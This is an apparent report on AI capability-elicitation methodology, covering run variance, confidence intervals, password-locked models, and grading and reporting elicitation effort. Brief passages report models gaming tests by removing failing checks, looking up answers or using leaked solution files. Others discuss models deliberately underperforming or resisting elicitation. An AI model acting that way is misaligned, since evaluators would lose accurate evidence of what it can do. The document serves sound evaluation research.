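An estimate of how hard a capability is to elicit is only as reliable as the evidence that an attempt succeeded or failed. A run can reach the target score by luck, or because the training taught the model something it didn't know. It can also fall short because of poor demonstrations, a bad prompt or a faulty copy of the model.

### Repeating the run

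Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes ten fresh copies of a model on 200 examples each, with a target score of 70%. Three copies reach the target, and the best of them scores 76%. If the evaluator reports only that 200 examples bring the model to 76%, anyone who repeats the training once will probably get a score below 70%. Reporting that three runs in ten reached the target is more informative.

Training runs can differ even with the same data and settings, because the software shuffles the examples and sets an adapter's starting values using random numbers, which depend on a number called the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with different seeds. Two scored about 76% and the third 68.7%, a bigger difference than any change to the data or training recipe had made. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*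 (2025) reports that when a one-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned five times in the same way, its score for harmful answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

The spread between runs depends on the task, so evaluators can't assume that a spread measured on one task holds for another. The variances in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 points on the steadiest task and 4.3 on the least steady. A run can also fail outright. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten runs of RoBERTa, a small older model, on one data set. In one run, the model never correctly identified the category it was supposed to detect.

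An evaluator should vary the examples and the wording of the prompt as well as the seed, since a second person would write both differently. Repeating runs can be expensive. Je and Raffel repeated their 210 fine-tuning runs with two more seeds, which took another 420 runs. An evaluator can save money by repeating only the runs that came near the target, since a run that misses by 40 points is unlikely to succeed with another seed.

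NAAIMES also recommends asking the model each test question several times, because its answers can vary even at temperature zero. For example, they may depend on which other requests the provider's computers are processing at the same time. But repeating the questions measures only how consistently one trained copy answers, and another trained copy may do worse.

### An interval for the share of successes

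Three successes in ten runs suggest a success rate of 30%, but the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. If evaluators calculated one after every experiment, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The usual formula for n runs, of which a share p succeeded, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With few runs this works badly. After ten failures in ten runs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though success were impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

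[p + z² ÷ 2n ± (z ÷ 2n) × √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96.

For three successes in ten, the part before the ± is 0.492 and the part after it is 0.343. Dividing their difference and their sum by 1.384 gives a range from 11% to 60%. The table compares the two formulas with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary.

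| Successes | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 28% | 0 to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 2 to 58% | 11 to 60% | 7 to 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100% | 72 to 100% | 69 to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 100 to 100% | 44 to 100% | 29 to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 21 to 39% | 22 to 40% | 21 to 40% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated results with known success rates. Even with 100 results, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, does not fix this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals from 15 yes-or-no results contained the true rate 69% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it 96% of the time.

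The Faroese specification requires all three writers to reach the target. Even if they do, the success rate among similar writers could be as low as 44%. Raising the lower end of the Wilson interval above 90% would take 35 successes without a failure, and few evaluators could afford that many writers.

Training with more seeds doesn't make up for having too few writers. Suppose three writers' examples each go through ten training runs with different seeds, and all the runs succeed for one writer and fail for the other two. Treating these as ten successes in 30 independent runs gives an interval of 19 to 51% for the success rate. But the outcome evidently depends on the writer, and counting one success in three writers gives 6 to 79%. Bowyer and colleagues found that formulas that assume independence also give intervals that are too narrow when test questions share a passage of text.

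The cost per success is therefore uncertain too. If each run costs $300, a success rate of 30% means about $1,000 per success, but with the interval of 11 to 60%, it could be anywhere from about $500 to $2,800.

### The Elicitation Game

Repeated runs show how often a method works, but a different method might work much better. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on models whose capabilities they had hidden behind a password, so they knew what each model could do. Some were ordinary password-locked models. For the rest, they adapted circuit-breaking, a technique others had designed to stop harmful answers by disrupting the internal activity that leads to them. The circuit-broken models were harder to unlock.

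On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the full capability of both kinds of model, while steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning brought out what the circuit-broken models could do. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

An evaluator who had only tried prompts would therefore have judged the circuit-broken models' multiple-choice ability correctly but misjudged their programming ability. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, but a program has to stay correct for many lines, which may give the lock more chances to interfere. A prompt that works on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that prompts are enough for longer work.

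In the abstract for the 2024 workshop version of their paper, Hofstätter and colleagues reported that steering, like prompting, worked on multiple-choice questions for both kinds of model, but in the 2025 conference abstract they reported that it failed. Neither abstract gives a reason for the change, though the models, the steering method or the standard for success may have been different. Le and colleagues later recovered nearly all the hidden accuracy of their password-locked models by setting the internal activity directly, so the failure probably doesn't extend to every form of steering. Because steering involves choices such as which layers to change and by how much, a grader should record a failure as applying only to the choices tested.

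### When the success is not elicitation

A model can reach the target without the ability the test is meant to measure. NAAIMES lists models that looked up the answers online, removed the checks their programs had failed, or found solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can guard against this by cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and reading transcripts of the runs.

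It is harder to detect when training taught the model a capability instead of bringing out one it already had. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter, since an attacker with the same 50 examples gets the same result either way, but it does matter when the evaluator draws conclusions about other tasks. If the examples taught the model 50 facts, the model may know little else about the subject. If they brought out a dormant skill, it may do well on many related tasks that nobody tested.

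Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a way to think about the difference. They borrow the mathematics of free energy from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and disorder. In their version, training balances a preference for rewarded answers against a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of reinforcement learning is then

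new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme if one treats answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the original model as the rewarded ones.

The formula shows how a large improvement can come entirely from elicitation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, and training gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right answer's probability rises to 13% with β = 0.2 and to 96% with β = 0.1. Training only multiplies the probability of an answer the model could already give, so a probability of zero would have stayed at zero.

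Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so requiring zero probability is too narrow a test of whether a behaviour is absent. Li and Liu therefore ask which behaviours a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training, and call this set the model's *accessible support*. In their terms, elicitation makes behaviours already in the set more likely, while creation enlarges the set. They distinguish four cases.

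| Li and Liu's term | The original model | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already shows the behaviour dependably under ordinary sampling | Demonstrations or rewards that make it steadier |
| Tail reweighting | Shows it rarely, but often enough to appear in many attempts | Rewarding or copying the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Would need a chain of unlikely steps that it seldom completes | Search, tools, or feedback on each step |
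| Unsupported | Never produces it | New information or a different way of learning |

Barrier crossing is the hard case to grade. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. If a program checks each step and lets the model retry it, the model needs only about 33 single-step tries. Li and Liu would call this closer to creation, because the search changes what the model can reach. But the model's knowledge hasn't changed, so it seems more useful to count the search and the checking program as part of the effort needed to elicit the capability.

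Li and Liu's main practical test is whether the original model already succeeds when given more attempts, which was also the question in the dispute over pass@k. They also suggest that when reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, an evaluator can fine-tune the original model on its own successful answers. If this works as well as reinforcement learning, the gain needed no outside demonstrations, although the program that selected the successful answers supplied some information.

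The paper makes an argument but reports no experiments, and Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to measure accessible support. What counts as accessible also depends on the evaluator's budget, so a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts can be accessible to one evaluator but not to another.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the skill

The most direct way to check whether training taught a capability, rather than bringing out a dormant one, is to give the same training to a model that never had the capability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) provide an early example in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, which examined whether fine-tuning removes what a model learned in pretraining. They trained small models to count how often certain letters occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count one particular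 letter. In the fine-tuning data, that letter often occurred exactly once more than another letter the models already counted well, so they could take the shortcut of counting the other letter and adding one.

Models that had seen little of the new letter in pretraining took the shortcut. They kept the old ability beneath a small change that Jain and colleagues call a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons (single computing units) brought much of the ability back. Further training also revived it quickly. Higher learning rates changed the models more deeply, so fine-tuning may sometimes remove an ability.

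Jain and colleagues then ran a test closer to ordinary language. They trained small models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then used fine-tuning to discourage twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for one of the fine-tuned models that started from the same share.

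| Steps of final training | Had learned twists before | Had never seen twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

By step 3,000, the control had caught up. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would have seen two similar successes, although the training had revived a skill in one model and taught it to the other. The difference shows only in the early scores, so evaluators should save scores throughout training.

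These percentages are rough. Nearly all the figures in the experiment are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the Wilson intervals at 30 steps overlap, at 33 to 77% for the first model and 14 to 56% for the control. The prediction errors are better evidence, because in the models that had learned twists before, they fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

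Developers can rarely afford to pretrain a large model twice to get such a control. They can use a model with filtered pretraining data if one exists, or teach the same model an invented language as a cheaper substitute. Changes in excess description length with the amount of data provide separate evidence.

An evaluator can also test the model on material that the training examples don't cover. In the Faroese case, the writers could supply only ferry notices, and the test could use weather warnings. If the model then used the right words for hail and gale, it couldn't have learned them from the examples, so good results would be strong evidence of a dormant ability in Faroese. Poor results would be harder to interpret, because the model might know the words and still need examples of that kind of notice.

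### When a failure is misleading

An attempt can fail because of how the model was served or prompted. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a model at reduced numerical precision or with the wrong prompt template, and the damage may be hard to see in an average score. Before concluding that the model lacks a capability, an evaluator can compare a few results with those published by the developer or other testers. A prompt that suits one model may also work badly on another. NAAIMES recommends always scoring answers the same way but allowing different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For a grade, this means giving every model the same budget for finding a prompt rather than the same prompt.

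Chance also produces false failures. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 28%. For longer series of failures, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs. That limit applies only to the method the evaluator used.

In its essay on capability elicitation and risk, Redwood Research considers whether failures with one set of methods are evidence of what other people could do. It treats a capability evaluation as an attempt to find an upper limit on what a model will do in use. How human attackers compare with the testers depends on labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the likely lone terrorists together. The team can also use any better method that researchers publish, but its failures don't rule out someone else inventing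 one.

Testers also have to allow for a model that does worse in the test than it would in use. Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning will correct this if the fault appears in the training tasks, the training penalises it, and the penalty removes it. A few examples are usually enough to remove a simple habit such as refusing. But each condition can fail. For example, if ten tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a fault that affects only one test task will never appear in training.

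Poor demonstrations can break the second condition. If the people who write them are worse at the task than the model could be, training rewards the model for imitating their mistakes. Demonstrations from Llama-7B held back Greenblatt and Roger's locked models in the same way. Reinforcement learning avoids demonstrations but has a similar problem when the people judging the answers can't recognise the best ones.

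Even excellent human demonstrations may not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. A person may prefer to think carefully and test once, while an agent can try many variations with little effort. Training the agent to work like the expert could remove a habit that makes it effective, and the evaluator would conclude that the capability was hard to bring out. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that suit the model, but only if the model happens to try them, and some tasks have far too many possible strategies to explore.

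The third condition fails when training is inefficient. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a team may not be able to afford enough of them. A rare fault adds so little to the total training error that training may leave it in place. Training may also be unable to bring out some abilities at all. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that learns from its own experience over a month of work, even though its developers can't successfully train it on tasks that long.

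One straightforward remedy is for people to put far more effort into a demonstration than the model puts into an attempt, for instance by spending a week judging or improving what an agent produced in five minutes. They can also propose a promising strategy that reinforcement learning keeps missing and check that the model follows it. Redwood Research suggests automating this with one model that proposes strategies and another that checks whether the agent carried them out competently. If performance still looks suspiciously poor, a person writes better actions for the agent to learn from. Developers can also leave a safety margin for whatever elicitation missed. A model may also resist elicitation, which would make its grade too reassuring.

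Redwood Research considers experiments the strongest evidence that a method works. A developer can try the method on models with deliberately hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and Roger did this, as did Hofstätter and colleagues. Natural failures may work differently, so Redwood Research recommends testing several kinds of hidden capability. But such a test can only show that a method recovers performance somebody has already seen. If a model's best possible performance has never appeared under any conditions, developers have no known maximum to compare the result with.

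## Turning measurements into grades when tasks differ

A single measurement is fairly easy to sort into a class, but a whole model is harder to classify because it can need very different amounts of help with different tasks. When Je and Raffel fine-tuned a Llama model on 30 tasks, it reached human-level accuracy on some with a few dozen examples but needed thousands on others. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompts were enough to bring out the circuit-broken models' capabilities on multiple-choice questions but not on code. Evo 2 learned some groups of viruses far more readily than others.

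### Setting the boundaries

A grader has to choose a unit and then set each grade boundary according to what some actor would have the resources to do. The scheme in the table is only an illustration. Its unit is the number of fine-tuning examples, and it assumes that the actor has the model's weights and takes six minutes to write each example.

| Grade | Examples needed | Who could write them |
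|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 20 | One person in two hours |
| B | 21 to 400 | One person in a 40-hour week |
| C | 401 to 8,000 | Five people in four weeks |
| D | 8,001 to 80,000 | Fifty people in four weeks |
| E | Target not reached with 80,000 | None of these |

Boundaries like these would give "easily" a meaning that a second evaluator could check. The American definition of a dual-use model gave it no such meaning. The boundaries are still a matter of judgement, since a grader could just as well have picked a team of ten as a team of five. The unit also has to suit the tasks. If each example were a legal brief that takes a day to write, 400 examples would be more than a year's work for one person, and the grader should count hours instead of examples.

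The scheme also needs a minimum reliability. A grader might require at least eight of ten training runs, each with newly drawn examples, to reach the target. (Eight successes in ten still leave a Wilson interval of 49 to 94% for the true rate.) Suppose three runs in ten reach the target with 300 examples, and nine in ten reach it with 2,000. Under the eight-in-ten rule the capability gets a C, but a grader who accepted three in ten would give it a B. The lower minimum makes more sense for a risk assessment, because an attacker whose training run fails can try again.

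Grade E means only that elicitation couldn't reach the target within the budget. It covers both a capability that needs 90,000 examples and one that no amount of elicitation would bring out. An evaluator who stopped after 400 examples can't award an E and should write "C or harder" instead.

### Two models and five rules

Suppose a law firm is considering two models, X and Y, for three tasks. The table gives the number of examples each model needs, with the grade in brackets.

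| | Sorting contracts | Summarising contracts | Translating contracts into Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 (A) | 500 (C) | 20,000 (D) |
| Model Y | 200 (B) | 200 (B) | 200 (B) |

To give each model a single grade, the grader needs a rule for combining the three figures. One option is the geometric mean, which for X is

(2 × 500 × 20,000)^(1/3) ≈ 271.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Easier to elicit |
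|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest task | 2 (A) | 200 (B) | X |
| Geometric mean | 271 (B) | 200 (B) | Y |
| Median | 500 (C) | 200 (B) | Y |
| Arithmetic mean | 6,834 (C) | 200 (B) | Y |
| Hardest task | 20,000 (D) | 200 (B) | Y |

X can therefore get any grade from A to D without a single new measurement.

The easiest task should set the grade when one success is enough to do the damage. If the three tasks were different ways of breaking into a company's network, an attacker with model X would choose the one that takes two examples. A developer deciding whether to publish X's weights should therefore grade X by that task.

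The law firm is in the opposite position if it needs all three tasks done, since it can't start using X fully until the translations are good enough. Comparing the models on their hardest tasks then shows which one will delay the firm. The total number of examples, 20,502 for X and 600 for Y, would be even more useful for planning the work, provided that examples of one task don't help with another. A firm that expects to need only one of the three tasks, and has no idea which, should use the arithmetic mean.

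The geometric mean suits a researcher who wants to compare how models respond to adaptation in general, because it treats every doubling alike. But it doesn't reflect the total work of adapting a model. If X's requirement for sorting contracts fell from two examples to one, its mean would fall from 271 to 215. The mean would also fall to 215 if the requirement for Faroese fell from 20,000 to 10,000, although the first change saves six minutes of writing and the second saves 1,000 hours. If a plain prompt were enough to sort the contracts, that task would need no examples and the mean would be zero, however hard the other two were.

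So each rule assumes something about who will use the model and for what. The results also depend on which tasks the grader tests. Adding tasks can only make a model look easier to elicit under the easiest-task rule, and can only make it look harder under the hardest-task rule, so a fair comparison between two models requires testing both on the same tasks. Under either mean, splitting one task into five similar ones makes it count five times.

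### Whether a few tasks predict the rest

None of this would matter much if models that needed more effort to bring out their ability on one task also needed more on the others. A grader could then measure the effort for a few tasks and infer the rest. Models that score higher on one test do tend to score higher on others.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Three underlying abilities, which the paper interprets as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variation between models. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, but a second method gave much the same three groups.

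The case looks stronger in a larger study from April 2026. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 models on 163 tasks and found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation. They used a method from educational testing, one simple version of which is

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

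where a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. Their program therefore chose each question in the light of the model's earlier answers, using a version of the formula with several abilities. After only 16 questions, it could predict a new model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. Most of the tasks were short, and the main analysis left out reasoning models, although a small trial with one gave similar results.

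An error of seven points could be small enough for a rough grade, if a similar method worked for scores after fine-tuning. In an earlier invented example, a model scored 66% after 100 examples and 73% after 200, so a seven-point error would put the number of examples off by a factor of two. That is much smaller than the gaps between the grade boundaries above, which are 10 to 20 times apart.

The best argument for a single grade comes from comparing models after adaptation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. Model rankings had differed from one benchmark to another, but after fine-tuning they were largely the same. They describe the table of scores as essentially rank one, which means that each score is close to the product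 of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two sets of mathematics problems, using a single training example followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that the best scores reached after post-training rise steadily with the computation used in training, while the scores of pretrained models often don't when compared across families.

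These studies suggest that models have something like a general potential. But the studies compare scores after equal adaptation, and scores can be closely related even when the amounts of elicitation needed are not, as three invented models show.

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Examples to reach 80% on task 1 | Examples to reach 80% on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1,000 |
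| Model Q | 40% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Model R | 60% | 70% | 1,000 | 10 |

The scores on the two tasks are perfectly correlated, but the model that needs the fewest examples for one task needs the most for the other. Comparing the models after 5,000 examples wouldn't reveal this either, because all three would have passed the target on both tasks by then. Such an extreme reversal is unlikely in real models, but Qwen and Llama on Countdown show that models with equal scores can need different amounts of training.

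The same kind of adaptation may help one ability while harming another. In the data Burnell and colleagues used, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). The models also differed in other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) comes closer to what a grader needs, because it correlates improvements instead of scores. The experimenters fine-tuned ten base models on each of ten data sets of 1,000 examples. Some models improved with almost every data set and others barely improved with any, which supports giving each model a single grade. But data sets that worked well together for one model could conflict in another, which counts against a single grade. The experiment can't settle the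 question because it used only one size of data set, so it doesn't show how many examples each model needed.

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how much training data it takes to elicit capabilities from many models on many tasks. Je and Raffel repeated their experiments on models from the Mistral and Qwen families, but three models are too few for a correlation. Testing 20 models on 30 tasks with seven sizes of data set would take 4,200 training runs, or 12,600 with three seeds each. The researchers could then hide some of the measurements and try to predict them from the rest, as Krumdick and colleagues did with scores.

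A strong model starts closer to the target on nearly every task, so it will tend to need fewer examples on all of them. The number of examples needed will therefore correlate across tasks simply because scores do. Comparing models with the same starting score would remove this effect. An easier approach would be to repeat the comparison by Zhang and colleagues at several data set sizes. If one model beat another on every task at every size, it would also reach any target with no more examples than the other. That would justify ranking the models, but it wouldn't show how far apart they are.

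### Prompts and workflows that suit some models

An evaluator who gives each model a single grade also assumes that the set-up treats all models fairly. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) tested this in May 2026 by giving six models the same 24 small jobs, such as correcting a file or reporting its contents in a fixed format, with three different prompts. The light prompt was two lines long. The balanced one added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could use, and the strict one had six stages with explicit success criteria. The table gives the share of jobs each model completed.

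| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The results don't support the common assumption that weaker models need more structure than stronger ones. The small Qwen model scored 0% with the light prompt, 58% with the balanced one and 4% with the strict one, while the equally small Gemma model did well with all three. An evaluator who gave every model the strict prompt might have concluded that the small Qwen needed a lot of training, even though a different prompt was enough to raise its score.

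All 18 of Gemini's failures with the longer prompts were answers in the wrong format, apparently because it explained its work instead of giving only the required output. It completed every editing and repair job whatever the prompt. In METR's terms, the 18 failures were probably spurious.

Cho sorts the models into four tiers, but three of the tiers contain only one model each, and the tier for the smallest models contains three that behaved quite differently. (The paper describes every tier as having a single model.) The results therefore apply to these six models and can't establish how a tier behaves. Each model also attempted each job only once per prompt. Gemini's fall from 95.8% to 58.3% is probably real, since the Wilson intervals (80 to 99% and 39 to 76%) don't overlap. The larger Qwen's rise from 75.0% to 91.7% amounts to four jobs and could easily be chance.

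A larger experiment also found no simple relation between ability and sensitivity to the set-up. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, using three scaffolds (programs that organise how a model plans and acts) with each model. The most capable of the three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Its best and worst scores on those questions differed by 14 points, or by 28 after Starace excluded attempts spoiled by a software fault. Some of the difference may be due to tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set.

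*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) suggests the opposite. In that study, AI systems built the scaffolds, and the weaker of two target models benefited much more. The gains came mainly from abilities the model already had but didn't use reliably, such as keeping to the answer format. A scaffold could make the stronger model's results worse. For now, a grader can't predict from a model's strength how much a scaffold will help. The practical solution is to try several scaffolds with every model and count the search as part of the effort needed to bring out its capabilities.

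Rankings may be more reliable than scores. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks in which the order of the models stayed stable even though their absolute scores became hard to predict. If that holds generally, a grader could still say which of two models is easier to elicit, but would have trouble assigning either to a class defined by a fixed number of examples.

### Gains that come from outside the model

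Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue in a June 2026 position paper that rules built around individual models are becoming less effective because more of the progress comes from elsewhere. They distinguish three sources of progress.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model runs. For example, they report that a technique for combining many answers brought a four-billion-parameter Qwen model level with OpenAI's much larger reasoning model o3-mini. *Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolds and specialised fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. *Asset gain* comes from things the developer doesn't have and can't test with, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed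 software vulnerabilities.

A model's grade describes the model together with the system the evaluator used to test it. Two evaluators testing identical weights could give the same capability a C and an A if the first used a plain prompt and the second a good scaffold. Each grade should therefore include the system used and the computation allowed per answer.

Restricted assets are harder to handle. A government that trains a model on secret weapons data may teach it things it never knew. An elicitation grade excludes teaching by definition, but the danger is just as real. The evaluator can only record that the test used no restricted assets, and a state that has them will have to run its own tests.

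Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, instead of trying to find the most a model could ever do. The boundaries in the illustrative scheme are defined this way. Goemans and colleagues also discuss models that keep learning after release, whose weights would change from week to week. A grade for such a model would apply only to the version the evaluator tested.

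### Model grades as a first screen

Goemans and colleagues discuss the obvious objection that the underlying model still limits what any system built on it can do. Many of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ordinary models improve, more people will be able to produce dangerous results. They want to supplement tests of individual models, not abandon them.

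A single grade for each model is also worth keeping for practical reasons. A developer publishes or withholds a model's weights as a whole, so someone has to make one decision about all its capabilities. Evaluators also don't have the resources to run a full set of measurements on every release. They can use a quick grade based on a few varied tasks to decide which models to examine properly.

Such a screen should use the easiest task and only add models to the list for full testing. A good result is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 20 dangerous tasks matter, and a handful of examples would bring out two of them. A screen that tests five tasks at random has a 55% chance of missing both, and one that tests ten has a 24% chance. Choosing tasks that differ as much as possible may help, but how much depends on how strongly the difficulty of bringing out capabilities is correlated across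 tasks, which nobody has yet measured properly.

### When a grade expires

The effort measured to bring out a capability is an upper bound on the effort required, so a grade tends to move only upward. As long as the weights, the access and the target stay the same, better methods can raise a C to a B, but a grade falls only if the original success was luck or a mistake.

If the number of examples needed halves at a steady rate, a grader can work out roughly when a grade will change:

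time left = halving time × log₂(current cost ÷ next boundary down).

If the number of examples a model needs halved every year, which is an invented rate, Model X's requirement for summarising contracts would fall from 500 to the boundary at 400 in about four months, moving it from C to B. In Faroese, its requirement would fall from 20,000 to 8,000 in about 16 months, moving it from D to C. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate, and it is unlikely to be steady, since one published trick can suddenly remove the need for most of the examples.

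Evaluators should therefore retest when new techniques appear, as well as on a fixed date. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for these techniques, then retesting released models. They expect gains from extra computation to be easier to forecast than gains from new systems. Scaffolds built by AI, like those in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, may also make grades go out of date sooner, because they reduce the skilled work needed to find a good method.

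### A format for reporting grades

The safest way to report the results is in a table with one row per task, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their decision. This example is for model X, with invented figures and a fourth task added to show a failure. Above the table, the evaluator would state the conditions all rows share: the exact version of the weights, full access to them, fine-tuning examples as the unit, no tools, no restricted assets, and one answer of at most 4,000 tokens per question.

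| Task and target | Least examples found | Grade | Runs that reached the target (95% interval) | Search budget, besides writing examples | Method | Tested | Retest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting contracts, 95% correct | 2 | A | 10 of 10 (72 to 100%) | 20 hours, $50 | Small adapter, many passes | October 2026 | Not needed |
| Summarising contracts, 80% acceptable to a lawyer | 500 | C | 8 of 10 (49 to 94%) | 60 hours, $400 | Adapter, three passes | October 2026 | February 2027 |
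| Translating into Faroese, 70% correct | 20,000 | D | 8 of 10 (49 to 94%) | 200 hours, $5,000 | Full fine-tuning | October 2026 | February 2028 |
| Translating into Greenlandic, 70% correct | More than 80,000 | E | 0 of 10 (0 to 28%) | 200 hours, $9,000 | Full fine-tuning | October 2026 | Any new method |

Sorting contracts needs no retest because A is already the easiest grade. The Greenlandic row has no date because the formula requires a measured cost, and the evaluator has only a lower limit on this method's cost.

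If the evaluator also publishes a single grade for X, they should include the rule used to assign it, as in "A by the easiest of four tasks". They should also list the methods that failed alongside the table.

The search budget matters most when readers compare models from different tables. Starace notes that METR, in its study of the length of tasks AI models can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. If a table omitted this, readers might mistake the effect of the extra tuning for a difference between the models.
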